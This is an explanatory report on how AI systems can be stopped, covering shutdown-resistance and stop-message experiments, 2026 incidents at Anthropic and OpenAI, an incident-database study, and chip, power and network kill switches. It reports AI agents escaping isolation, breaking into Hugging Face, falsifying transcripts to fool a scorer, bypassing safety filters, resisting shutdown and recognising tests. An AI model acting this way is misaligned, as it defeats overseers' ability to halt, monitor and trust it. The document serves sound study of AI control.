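| Computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The rate varied widely between models. Across all four kinds of message, it was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. The best single combination of message, model and set-up halted 98% of the agents. The rates fell sharply when the agent's operator told it in advance to ignore stop messages, as a criminal presumably would. For example, the text from the automated search halted 71% of all trials with Grok 4.3 under normal conditions, but only 31% after such an instruction.

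Some messages stopped a model even after its safety training was removed. Lee and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 that someone had stripped of this training. It never refused a harmful request on its own, and the legal warning almost never stopped it, but the two strongest messages stopped it more than a third of the time.

These rates are likely higher than a website owner would achieve, because the researchers made sure that the agent received the message. A real agent might never visit the right page, or might discard the text before the model reads it. Each figure also comes from a single run. The poor results on harmless tasks mean that a site displaying the strongest messages everywhere would also drive away legitimate agents. Lee and colleagues suggest placing these messages only where an agent could do serious damage, such as on payment pages.

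This method may also become less effective as models improve. It exploits the same weakness as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an agent. Developers are training models to resist such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to injected instructions rose from 96.23% with the company's previous model to 99.79%. Those attacks tried to redirect the agent rather than halt it, so the figures may not apply exactly to stop orders. But a model that ignores strangers' instructions will probably ignore a stranger's order to stop, unless it can verify that the order comes from someone entitled to give it. Lee and colleagues regard their messages as a stopgap until websites and agents share an authenticated channel for stop orders.

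### What developers report about newer models

Developers have since replaced o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and the 2025 resistance rates may not apply to their successors. Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with a new model. The safety overview in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives no rate of shutdown resistance, and neither does the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both released in September 2026.

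The headline results come from a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. It measures a related behaviour, whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the public product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The same kind of pressure caused resistance in the maths experiment, where obeying an instruction would have kept the model from finishing its task. The improvement is therefore encouraging for shutdown too, but the evidence is indirect, and its strength also depends on the number of trials.

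OpenAI also ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after release, the company added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not prove reliability across settings.

Some of Anthropic's results come from real use inside the company, where monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal. This fits the task-completion explanation of the maths experiment. Helper agents without permission checks would also be harder to stop,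 even if the model started them only to finish the task.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model resists shutdown 30% of the time when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of trials, researchers will measure a resistance rate of 0.2 × 30% = 6%. Running more trials would narrow the margin of error around 6% without correcting the underestimate.

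Suspicion that a shutdown notice is part of the test can also increase resistance. Google DeepMind found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with a shutdown it had no advance warning of, its written reasoning mentioned the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of cases. When researchers had told the model to comply, there were fewer failures, but its reasoning mentioned this possibility in 89% of them. A model that takes the notice for a puzzle may try to get round it to succeed at the test. Some of the resistance in these experiments might therefore disappear in a setting that the model believed was real.

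Chen and colleagues tried to measure the effect directly by telling GPT-4.1 either that its actions would have real consequences or that the scenario was fictional. It took the harmful action in 21.25% of the scenarios presented as real and 18.75% of those presented as fictional. This difference of ten scenarios out of 400 could easily be chance. Telling a model that a scenario is real also does not ensure that the model treats it as real.

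Newer models mention testing more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more than earlier models. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra did it much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra before release, concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned.

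Discarding the trials in which a model mentions a test is not enough to fix this, because a model may recognize signs of a test without writing about them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Monitoring real use and making tests closely resemble ordinary work should help, though a model with information about the monitoring might adjust to that too.

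### From experiments to deployed agents

Researchers who study shutdown resistance look for conditions that produce it, so the highest rates they report do not predict how often models would resist in ordinary deployment. Still, if a model ignores a stop instruction in one realistic setting, people know not to rely on the instruction alone. It is harder to generalize from a setting where the model complies, because the next one may include another AI model, a conflicting task or a different system prompt.

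Records of real use suggest that serious cases are rare. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had not seen Claude's behaviour in the blackmail experiment repeated in deployment. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, cites a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that searched 180,000 transcripts and found 698 cases of AI systems acting deceptively or against their users' intentions. That is about 0.4%, counting every kind of misbehaviour. Such counts omit cases the reviewers missed. And even at a rate of one response in 10,000, an agent that produces a million responses a month would misbehave about 100 times a month.

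Most of the experiments are also short, and the threat of shutdown is obvious. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that neither of the self-preservation studies it reviewed tested slower strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources long before anyone orders a stop. An agent that works for weeks would have more opportunity to use these strategies than one solving a list of maths problems.

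In Palisade's experiment, the model could change the computer environment that contained the shutdown mechanism. The result shows what some models did with that access, not how they would fare against a shutdown mechanism outside their reach, such as a breaker in a locked room. Palisade recorded whether the model kept working, while KILLBENCH recorded whether the agent halted but not whether the harmful task would have succeeded.

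A company can get more relevant evidence by rehearsing shutdowns of its own agent in a copy of its own systems, with the prompts it uses in practice. The manufacturer could stop its purchasing agent halfway through an order, with a deadline approaching and helper agents running, then check whether every process has ended and what has happened to the order. A long run of successful rehearsals would put a probable upper limit on the failure rate under those conditions, provided that the agent did not treat the rehearsals as tests and nobody had since changed the model or its system prompt.

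## What happened when real AI systems had to be stopped

Twice in the summer of 2026, people had to stop advanced AI systems that were already running, and both stops left detailed records. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a government order. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, expelled a group of AI agents from its servers and later learned that they were OpenAI's. The first stop took hours and the second took days, but in their accounts the companies do not attribute either delay to a system resisting shutdown.

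### Anthropic, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told the Trump administration that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

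A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent it.

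The directive allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic cut off their access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people therefore went offline for everyone. The company's other models kept running.

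The software developer Simon Willison (2026) timed the shutdown with a script that sent a greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 p.m. and was unavailable at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Other users may have lost access at different times, but Axios also reports that the shutdown happened at about 10 p.m.

Restoring access took much longer. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, about 19 days after the shutdown, though customers of other companies' cloud platforms had to wait longer. By 1 July Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but flags harmless programming work more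 often than before.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion using AI software that sorts security alerts. Its staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They did not know whose agents these were or which model ran them.

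The agents came from an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another, had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's own technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July and gives this history of the company's response:

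| Date | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team notices an agent exchanging messages and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5–7 July | Responders take a compromised internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials; hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
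| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A new alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face and blocks the test from running at all |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the main model's family |
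| 29 July | They find and shut down one more version |

Hugging Face could remove the agents without knowing who owned them, because it controlled its own machines. But its measures did not affect the agents' own computers, which were at OpenAI. The agents could have turned to another target, and some were still breaking into OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

It is also uncertain how much Hugging Face's response did to end the attack. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's staff and software with detecting and stopping the activity. METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that the attack then wound down. Hugging Face does not say exactly when it detected the attack. If it did so after the weekend of 11–12 July, many of the agents had already stopped running.

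### The two stops against the five conditions

A reliable stop requires people to notice the danger, decide to act, find the right components, halt them and leave the system in a safe state. OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong several times, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May one team saw agents sending messages, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that this was happening or why it mattered. A warning also failed to reach anyone who would act on it at Knight Capital, where 97 e-mails went unread.

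OpenAI has since deployed a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and it calculates that this monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the company ran the calculation after it knew what to look for, and the next incident may involve behaviour that nobody has described to the monitor.

The agents also falsified some of the evidence. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where the agent had run a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors and graders see. Both can be true because a log can accurately record a misleading command. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. Still, anyone deciding whether to stop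 the agents would have relied on the same kind of record.

The slowest step in June was deciding to act, because the two sides disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic argued that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A person familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

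The directive is unpublished, so outsiders can't fully judge who was right. If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal stopped two models but removed little danger, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Nearly nine hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the shutdown. Anthropic had no formal order for about half of that time, and an informal demand had not been enough to get the models shut down. In a fast-moving emergency, such a delay could matter more than how quickly the switch works.

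Anthropic had little trouble finding its models, since it ran the service and controlled access to it. It could not have recalled an open-weight model this way, because other people would already have had copies. But Anthropic could not identify the users the order covered. A company that could check nationality might have carried out the narrow stop the government asked for. Anthropic could not, so it had to choose between a broader stop and disobeying the order.

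OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to discover that its own agents were involved. Responders made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI then had to find every running version of the model family. On 29 July, six days after staff had reported the family shut down, it discovered a version still running that received little traffic. That version could have been missed without any agent hiding it, because a large company can lose track of what it is running.

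On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. One agent solved its assigned problem three minutes before that first attempt. OpenAI later set 30-minute deadlines for alerting staff and for ruling out a false alarm, which should shorten such delays. It is also building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, and a system that automatically ends a test if on-call staff don't respond.

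Both shutdowns had side effects. For at least two weeks, the June order kept Mythos 5 from people who had been using it to protect computer systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the loss of Fable 5 "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and other early users. Anthropic's older models limited the disruption, and the error message Willison received suggested one of them, Opus 4.8. A company whose product depended on abilities found only in the newer model would have been worse off.

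In July, the halted agents left behind tools that still worked for other agents. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model from those in the Hugging Face attack. They found keys and code that the earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access. After stopping the tests, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI could not undo the download of four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

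During its recovery, Hugging Face also wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. This would matter more if hosted models were widely withdrawn, because responders could lose access to them too.

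*The Law of Stop* presents the July incident as evidence that resistance to the mechanisms meant to "hold or halt" an agent is no longer confined to the laboratory. The agents got around controls that were supposed to isolate them, which is strong evidence of resistance to being held. The evidence of resistance to being halted is weaker, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, and OpenAI's account does not describe them trying to keep their runs going once responders began to end them.

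### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Two famous cases may not be typical. To find out what usually happens, Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version contains 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer the questions for the other 1,400.

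The models first classified incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, which excluded 187 and left 1,213. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved disagreements using rules written beforehand and personally decided the hardest cases, including disputed cases of physical harm.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from these sources:

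| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A government agency or official | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

In most cases, an institution decided to stop the system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages, and American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

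For the 972 incidents without a stop, the models also recorded why. In 340, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. Authority was missing for COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias for years, and any court could have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it.

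The missing element varied with the kind of harm. It was authority in 92% of the cases of economic harm, 90% of harms to society and 83% of harms from information, such as deepfakes. For physical harm, it was authority in only 20%, and technology in the rest. The degree of autonomy made a similar difference:

| System | Incidents | Share with a stop | Share of missing stops that lacked authority |
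|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that only return an output or react | 883 | 18% | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 23% | 58% |
| Systems that act over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 32% | 14% |

More autonomous systems were more likely to be stopped, even when Perez controlled for the type of harm. The 32% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way from random variation alone. Perez leaves open whether more autonomous systems were stopped more often because people are warier of them or because they are more dangerous.

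The result is weaker evidence about AI agents than it seems, because 81 of the 120 incidents in the most autonomous group involved physical harm. That group includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, which have an owner, a known location and often a permit that a regulator can suspend. The purchasing agent also has an owner, but its copies, credentials and helper programs are harder to locate than a car.

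Systems almost never resisted being stopped. Perez counts two cases. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Both are doubtful examples. Cruise said its car was moving to a safer place to stop, and Grok's developer blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

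### What the 80% leaves out

The database records reported incidents, so a stop that prevents all harm may never appear in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that people stop 800 of 1,000 dangerous systems in time, and that reporters hear about 1% of these and 16% of the other 200. The database would then contain 8 systems that people stopped and 32 that nobody stopped. As in Perez's data, 80% of the recorded systems would not have been stopped, although people had stopped 80% of all the dangerous systems. The real bias is probably smaller, since the database also includes near misses, but nobody knows its size.

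Coding errors are a second source of doubt. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but because most incidents had no stop, two coders who picked answers at random in the same proportions would have agreed in about 63%. On whether a stop was possible, the models agreed in 60% of incidents, compared with about 41% expected by chance. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the answer in five. These errors are unlikely to overturn the earlier 80% finding, which would rise to about 86% if Perez resolved contested cases the other way. They are more likely to affect the finer distinctions between kinds of missing stop.

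The balance between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on how AI-generated content spreading on platforms is classified. Perez treated it as a legal gap, reasoning that the main problem for victims is the lack of an enforceable duty to remove it. The coding rules also note that platforms can't reliably screen for such content in advance, so another researcher might call these gaps technical. If every informational harm were counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 43%, though that is an extreme assumption because not all of those harms are deepfakes.

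Perez's coders classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle, partly because they interpreted "possible" broadly. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. The coders treated this as a missing technical stop, because a system that recognised the danger in time could have intervened. But such a system would be better collision avoidance. Giving someone the power to halt the car would not have helped, because neither the driver nor the car had detected the danger.

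Some other harms end as soon as the system acts, or continue without it. In the same year, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but this does not count as a stop in Perez's data because the collision was already over. A fake image can keep circulating after its generator goes offline. The 80% therefore includes both systems that people could have halted while the damage was happening and systems whose damage no off-switch could have ended. A company would need separate figures for the two groups to know how much an off-switch would help.

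### A stop ordered by an impostor

An off-switch can also fail by letting the wrong person use it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave AI agents e-mail accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, and twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes as attackers. One researcher, the impostor mentioned earlier, copied an owner's display name and got the agent to shut down, delete its files and hand over control. The agent had compared account numbers and rejected him in a channel where it already knew the owner, but it accepted the display name in a new private channel.

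The agent stopped when told to, which is one thing people require of an off-switch. But the deleted files meant that stopping did not leave the system in a safe state, and the transfer of control gave the impostor a say in whether the agent ever ran again. Shapira and colleagues also found several cases where agents reported finishing a task but the state of the computer showed otherwise. An owner should therefore check that the processes have ended, even if the agent reports that it has shut down.

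Fake stop orders could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a company needs to stop its purchasing agent in an emergency once every five years, while pranksters, competitors and extortionists send 20 fake stop orders a year. If the agent recognises 95% of the fakes, it will still obey one a year, or five for each real emergency. Training it to be more suspicious would reduce the false stops but might make it doubt a real order from its manager.

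Checking the sender's account or requiring a digital signature avoids much of this trade-off, because the agent no longer has to guess who is writing. Neither check shows whether the sender has good reasons. Anthropic, for example, knew who had sent the June directive and still thought it was a mistake.

### What incidents and experiments can each establish

Researchers who study shutdown resistance usually build the shutdown mechanism themselves and know where every copy of the model is. No experiment on shutdown resistance has included a government that bans only some users, or a company that can't tell which users those are. Real incidents show other problems that experiments leave out, such as an alert that staff misjudge, a version of the model missing from the list of those to stop, or hours of argument over whether an order is justified. They also show what people lose when a system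 they depend on is stopped.

Incident reports can't show how often a system would resist being stopped, because almost nobody records when a model stops without trouble. Two cases among 1,213 reported harms could reflect millions of uneventful shutdowns or very few attempts to stop a capable agent. The database snapshot also predates the events of June and July. In experiments, researchers count every trial and can detect a tendency to resist before it causes damage.

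Experiments are also better than investigations of real incidents at finding causes. When Google DeepMind told a model that shutdown took priority over its maths problems, the resistance disappeared, which is good evidence that unclear instructions had caused it. METR could read the reasoning of more than a thousand July agents but could not explain why so many runs ended on 12 July. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that investigators need to be able to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts and interview staff. For deeper investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

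OpenAI has turned part of the July incident into a test that measures how often a model breaks into computer systems during the same hacking exercise. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions of the public product. This suggests that the July agents were unusually dangerous because of how OpenAI had set them up for that exercise. But agents in a test can still do real damage. The July agents knew that their work would be scored, and they broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked.

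## Shutdown mechanisms that do not need the AI's cooperation

When OpenAI's staff ended the July test runs, they didn't need the agents' cooperation, because they could stop the programs the agents ran in. Every AI system depends on accounts, servers, network connections, chips and electricity, and losing any of these can halt it whatever its goals are. A capable system might prepare for this, for example by copying itself elsewhere. But people can inspect a server room or a list of accounts far more easily than a model's goals.

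The table below extends a ladder of responses by Colgan and colleagues. The times are rough estimates, measured from when someone decides to act.

| Measure | Who must act | Time to take effect | What it misses | Built or tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Developer, deployer or service | Seconds to minutes | Accounts nobody knows about | In daily use |
| Stop servers | Developer or data-centre operator | Minutes | Copies on other machines | In daily use |
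| Isolate networks | Cloud and network companies | Minutes for one site, longer for many | Any forgotten route | Routine for single sites |
| Let chip permissions expire | Holders of the signing keys | Up to several days | Older chips | Simple versions on sale; secure ones only designed |
| Cut grid power | Utility or government | Seconds, after a legal process of unknown length | Backup power; other sites | Data centres have kept running through grid disconnections |
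| National or global shutdown | Governments and many companies | Hours to days | Machines abroad or off the network | Paper exercises |

### Accounts, servers and networks

A service checks each request against its own records, so once staff revoke a credential, the agent can't use it. But finding every credential is difficult. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within days of losing their credentials in July. Credentials that expire partly solve this problem. If every login lapses after 15 minutes unless an outside program renews it, staff can halt all renewals without knowing which logins the agent holds. However, an agent that controlled the renewal program could still renew its own logins.

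Stopping a server is just as quick, but the developer may not control the server. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It hides this from the firm with false logs. The developer's licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on. The data-centre operator could switch those machines off if it was willing and someone told it which ones they were.

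Network companies could instead cut the building's connections. The agent would keep computing but could no longer reach its victims. This would fail if the companies missed even one connection, and Colgan and colleagues think the legal powers to order so many private companies to disconnect the building are ill-suited, untested or both.

These measures also have to stop copies faster than the system makes them. Suppose responders find and stop 10 copies an hour, and each copy makes another every 20 hours. Since 200 copies would make 10 new ones an hour, the responders have to start before there are 200. If they start when there are more, the number keeps growing. If a more capable system needed only two hours to make a copy, they would have to start before there were 20.

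*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades such measures by technical readiness. It rates controls at data centres, including switches for the chips inside, as "high", meaning that no technological hurdle remains. It rates controls built into chips, in software and on consumer computers as "low", the grade for ideas without working prototypes. The grades are preliminary, but they suggest that the most technically ready switches are those that operators of large data centres already have.

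### Chips that stop without permission

Nobody can reliably send an off signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes chips that run only while they receive a keep-alive signal. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would control a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data the right way, and would work as follows:

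1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its operation is blocked.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a secret key. The result is a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
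5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

Each licence works with only one nonce, and the block generates a new nonce every time, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The public key can only check signatures, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find no secret for forging licences. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

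Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't halt legitimate users. But a dangerous system could also keep running for days after the authoriser stopped issuing licences. With three-day licences, each renewed as it ran out, a chip would run for another day and a half on average. One-hour licences would stop it much sooner, but would also stop a hospital's chips whenever the connection failed for more than an hour. Each licence permits a set number of operations rather than hours, so it would last twice as long on a chip running at half speed.

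The basic design switches a whole chip on or off and can't distinguish one model from another. If people didn't know which chips a dangerous system was using, the authoriser would have to refuse everyone. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular models or tasks.

**Tamper resistance.** Petrie designed the blocks to withstand a secret project with $1 billion to spend on unlocking at least 10,000 chips, and considers a government that has the chips a harder case. Attackers could disturb the voltage to make a block skip its check, or rewire circuits with an ion beam. They would have to do this to most of the blocks on each chip without damaging nearby circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts this with a design that puts all enforcement in one processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where one successful break-in could be enough.

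However, ten thousand copies of one circuit share any mistake in its design. An attacker who found such a mistake, or broke the signature method with a quantum computer, might defeat them all. Petrie therefore wants several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. A manufacturer could also add a backdoor, so inspectors would have to take apart a sample of finished chips. Petrie describes no prototype, so these defences are untested.

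**Key custody.** Anyone who stole the signing key could keep any chip running, and anyone who destroyed every copy of it could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum, meaning that several independent parties must act together to sign. Petrie does not settle who these parties should be, but mentions national regulators and countries in an international agreement. They could not review each licence personally, because a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need 20 billion licences a day. Software would have to sign them, and an attacker who controlled that software could issue licences without stealing the key.

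**Older chips.** New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in use doubles every ten months. If every new chip had security blocks and that rate continued, today's chips would provide only a sixteenth of the total computing power after 40 months. But most of them could still be working, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

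Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), was to update the firmware (built-in software) of chips already sold. That would be quicker, but Petrie warns that a skilled physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it, and owners who wanted to avoid control could decline the update. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an existing licensing system, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. This shows that chips can check licences, but not that the checks could withstand attacks by a government laboratory, since a billing system doesn't need to.

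### Cutting a data centre's power

Cutting the electricity stops both old and new chips. An operator inside the building can open its breakers and keep the generators off. A utility can only disconnect the grid supply, after which batteries and diesel generators take over. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

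They conclude that no federal or state official in the United States could currently cut an escaped system's power both quickly and legally. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order to the operator, and grid disconnection would be "at best a weak backstop". A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on machines that people can identify. If the system threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

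Gruetzemacher proposes that people keep a physical way to rapidly shut down all large power plants and grids, one that no attacker could bypass through software alone. Restarting them would require two people to prove their identity in person. The same arrangement would suit a data centre, where it would cause much less disruption than cutting off a region's power.

### National and global measures

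Governments could order many shutdowns at once. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes an American bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model. National orders can reach further than intended. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls the result of June's order against Anthropic a "de facto global shutdown". RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

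Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had already spread around the world, or soon would. Vermeer finds serious problems with every option:

| Option | Main obstacles | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose pulses damage electronics | Shielded equipment may survive; a global effect could take hundreds of warheads | Massive, especially to power grids; possible nuclear retaliation |
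| Withdrawing internet routes | Needs control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably foreign | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and industry |
| Shutting down the system that looks up internet addresses | The AI could use numeric addresses directly | Similar, mostly after about a day |
| Disconnecting exchanges and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, counting planned ones; private and satellite links remain | Similar, and some regions could lose contact entirely |
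| Releasing other AI programs against it | Speculative; the programs may lose, or escape control | Less than the other options if it works |

Disabling an AI's computers with electromagnetic pulses would take many nuclear explosions. One explosion at a suitable height produces a pulse of more than 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. A windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold, so computers inside data centres might survive while the power grid failed. The pulses could reduce humanity's ability to respond more than the AI's ability to attack. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

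Address lookup, which translates website names into numeric addresses, may be the easiest part of the internet to attack. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But copies of the records on other computers would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could avoid lookup altogether by remembering the numeric addresses. Physical disconnection would be more thorough. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. Even so, attacks on the internet would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from individual machines without using the internet to coordinate.

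Vermeer considers using other AI programs against a rogue AI more likely to work. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, while "hunter/killer" programs would find and delete it. The hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. However, a hunter restricted enough for people to control might be too restricted to beat the rogue AI. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but warns that the rogue AI could find it and use it against them.

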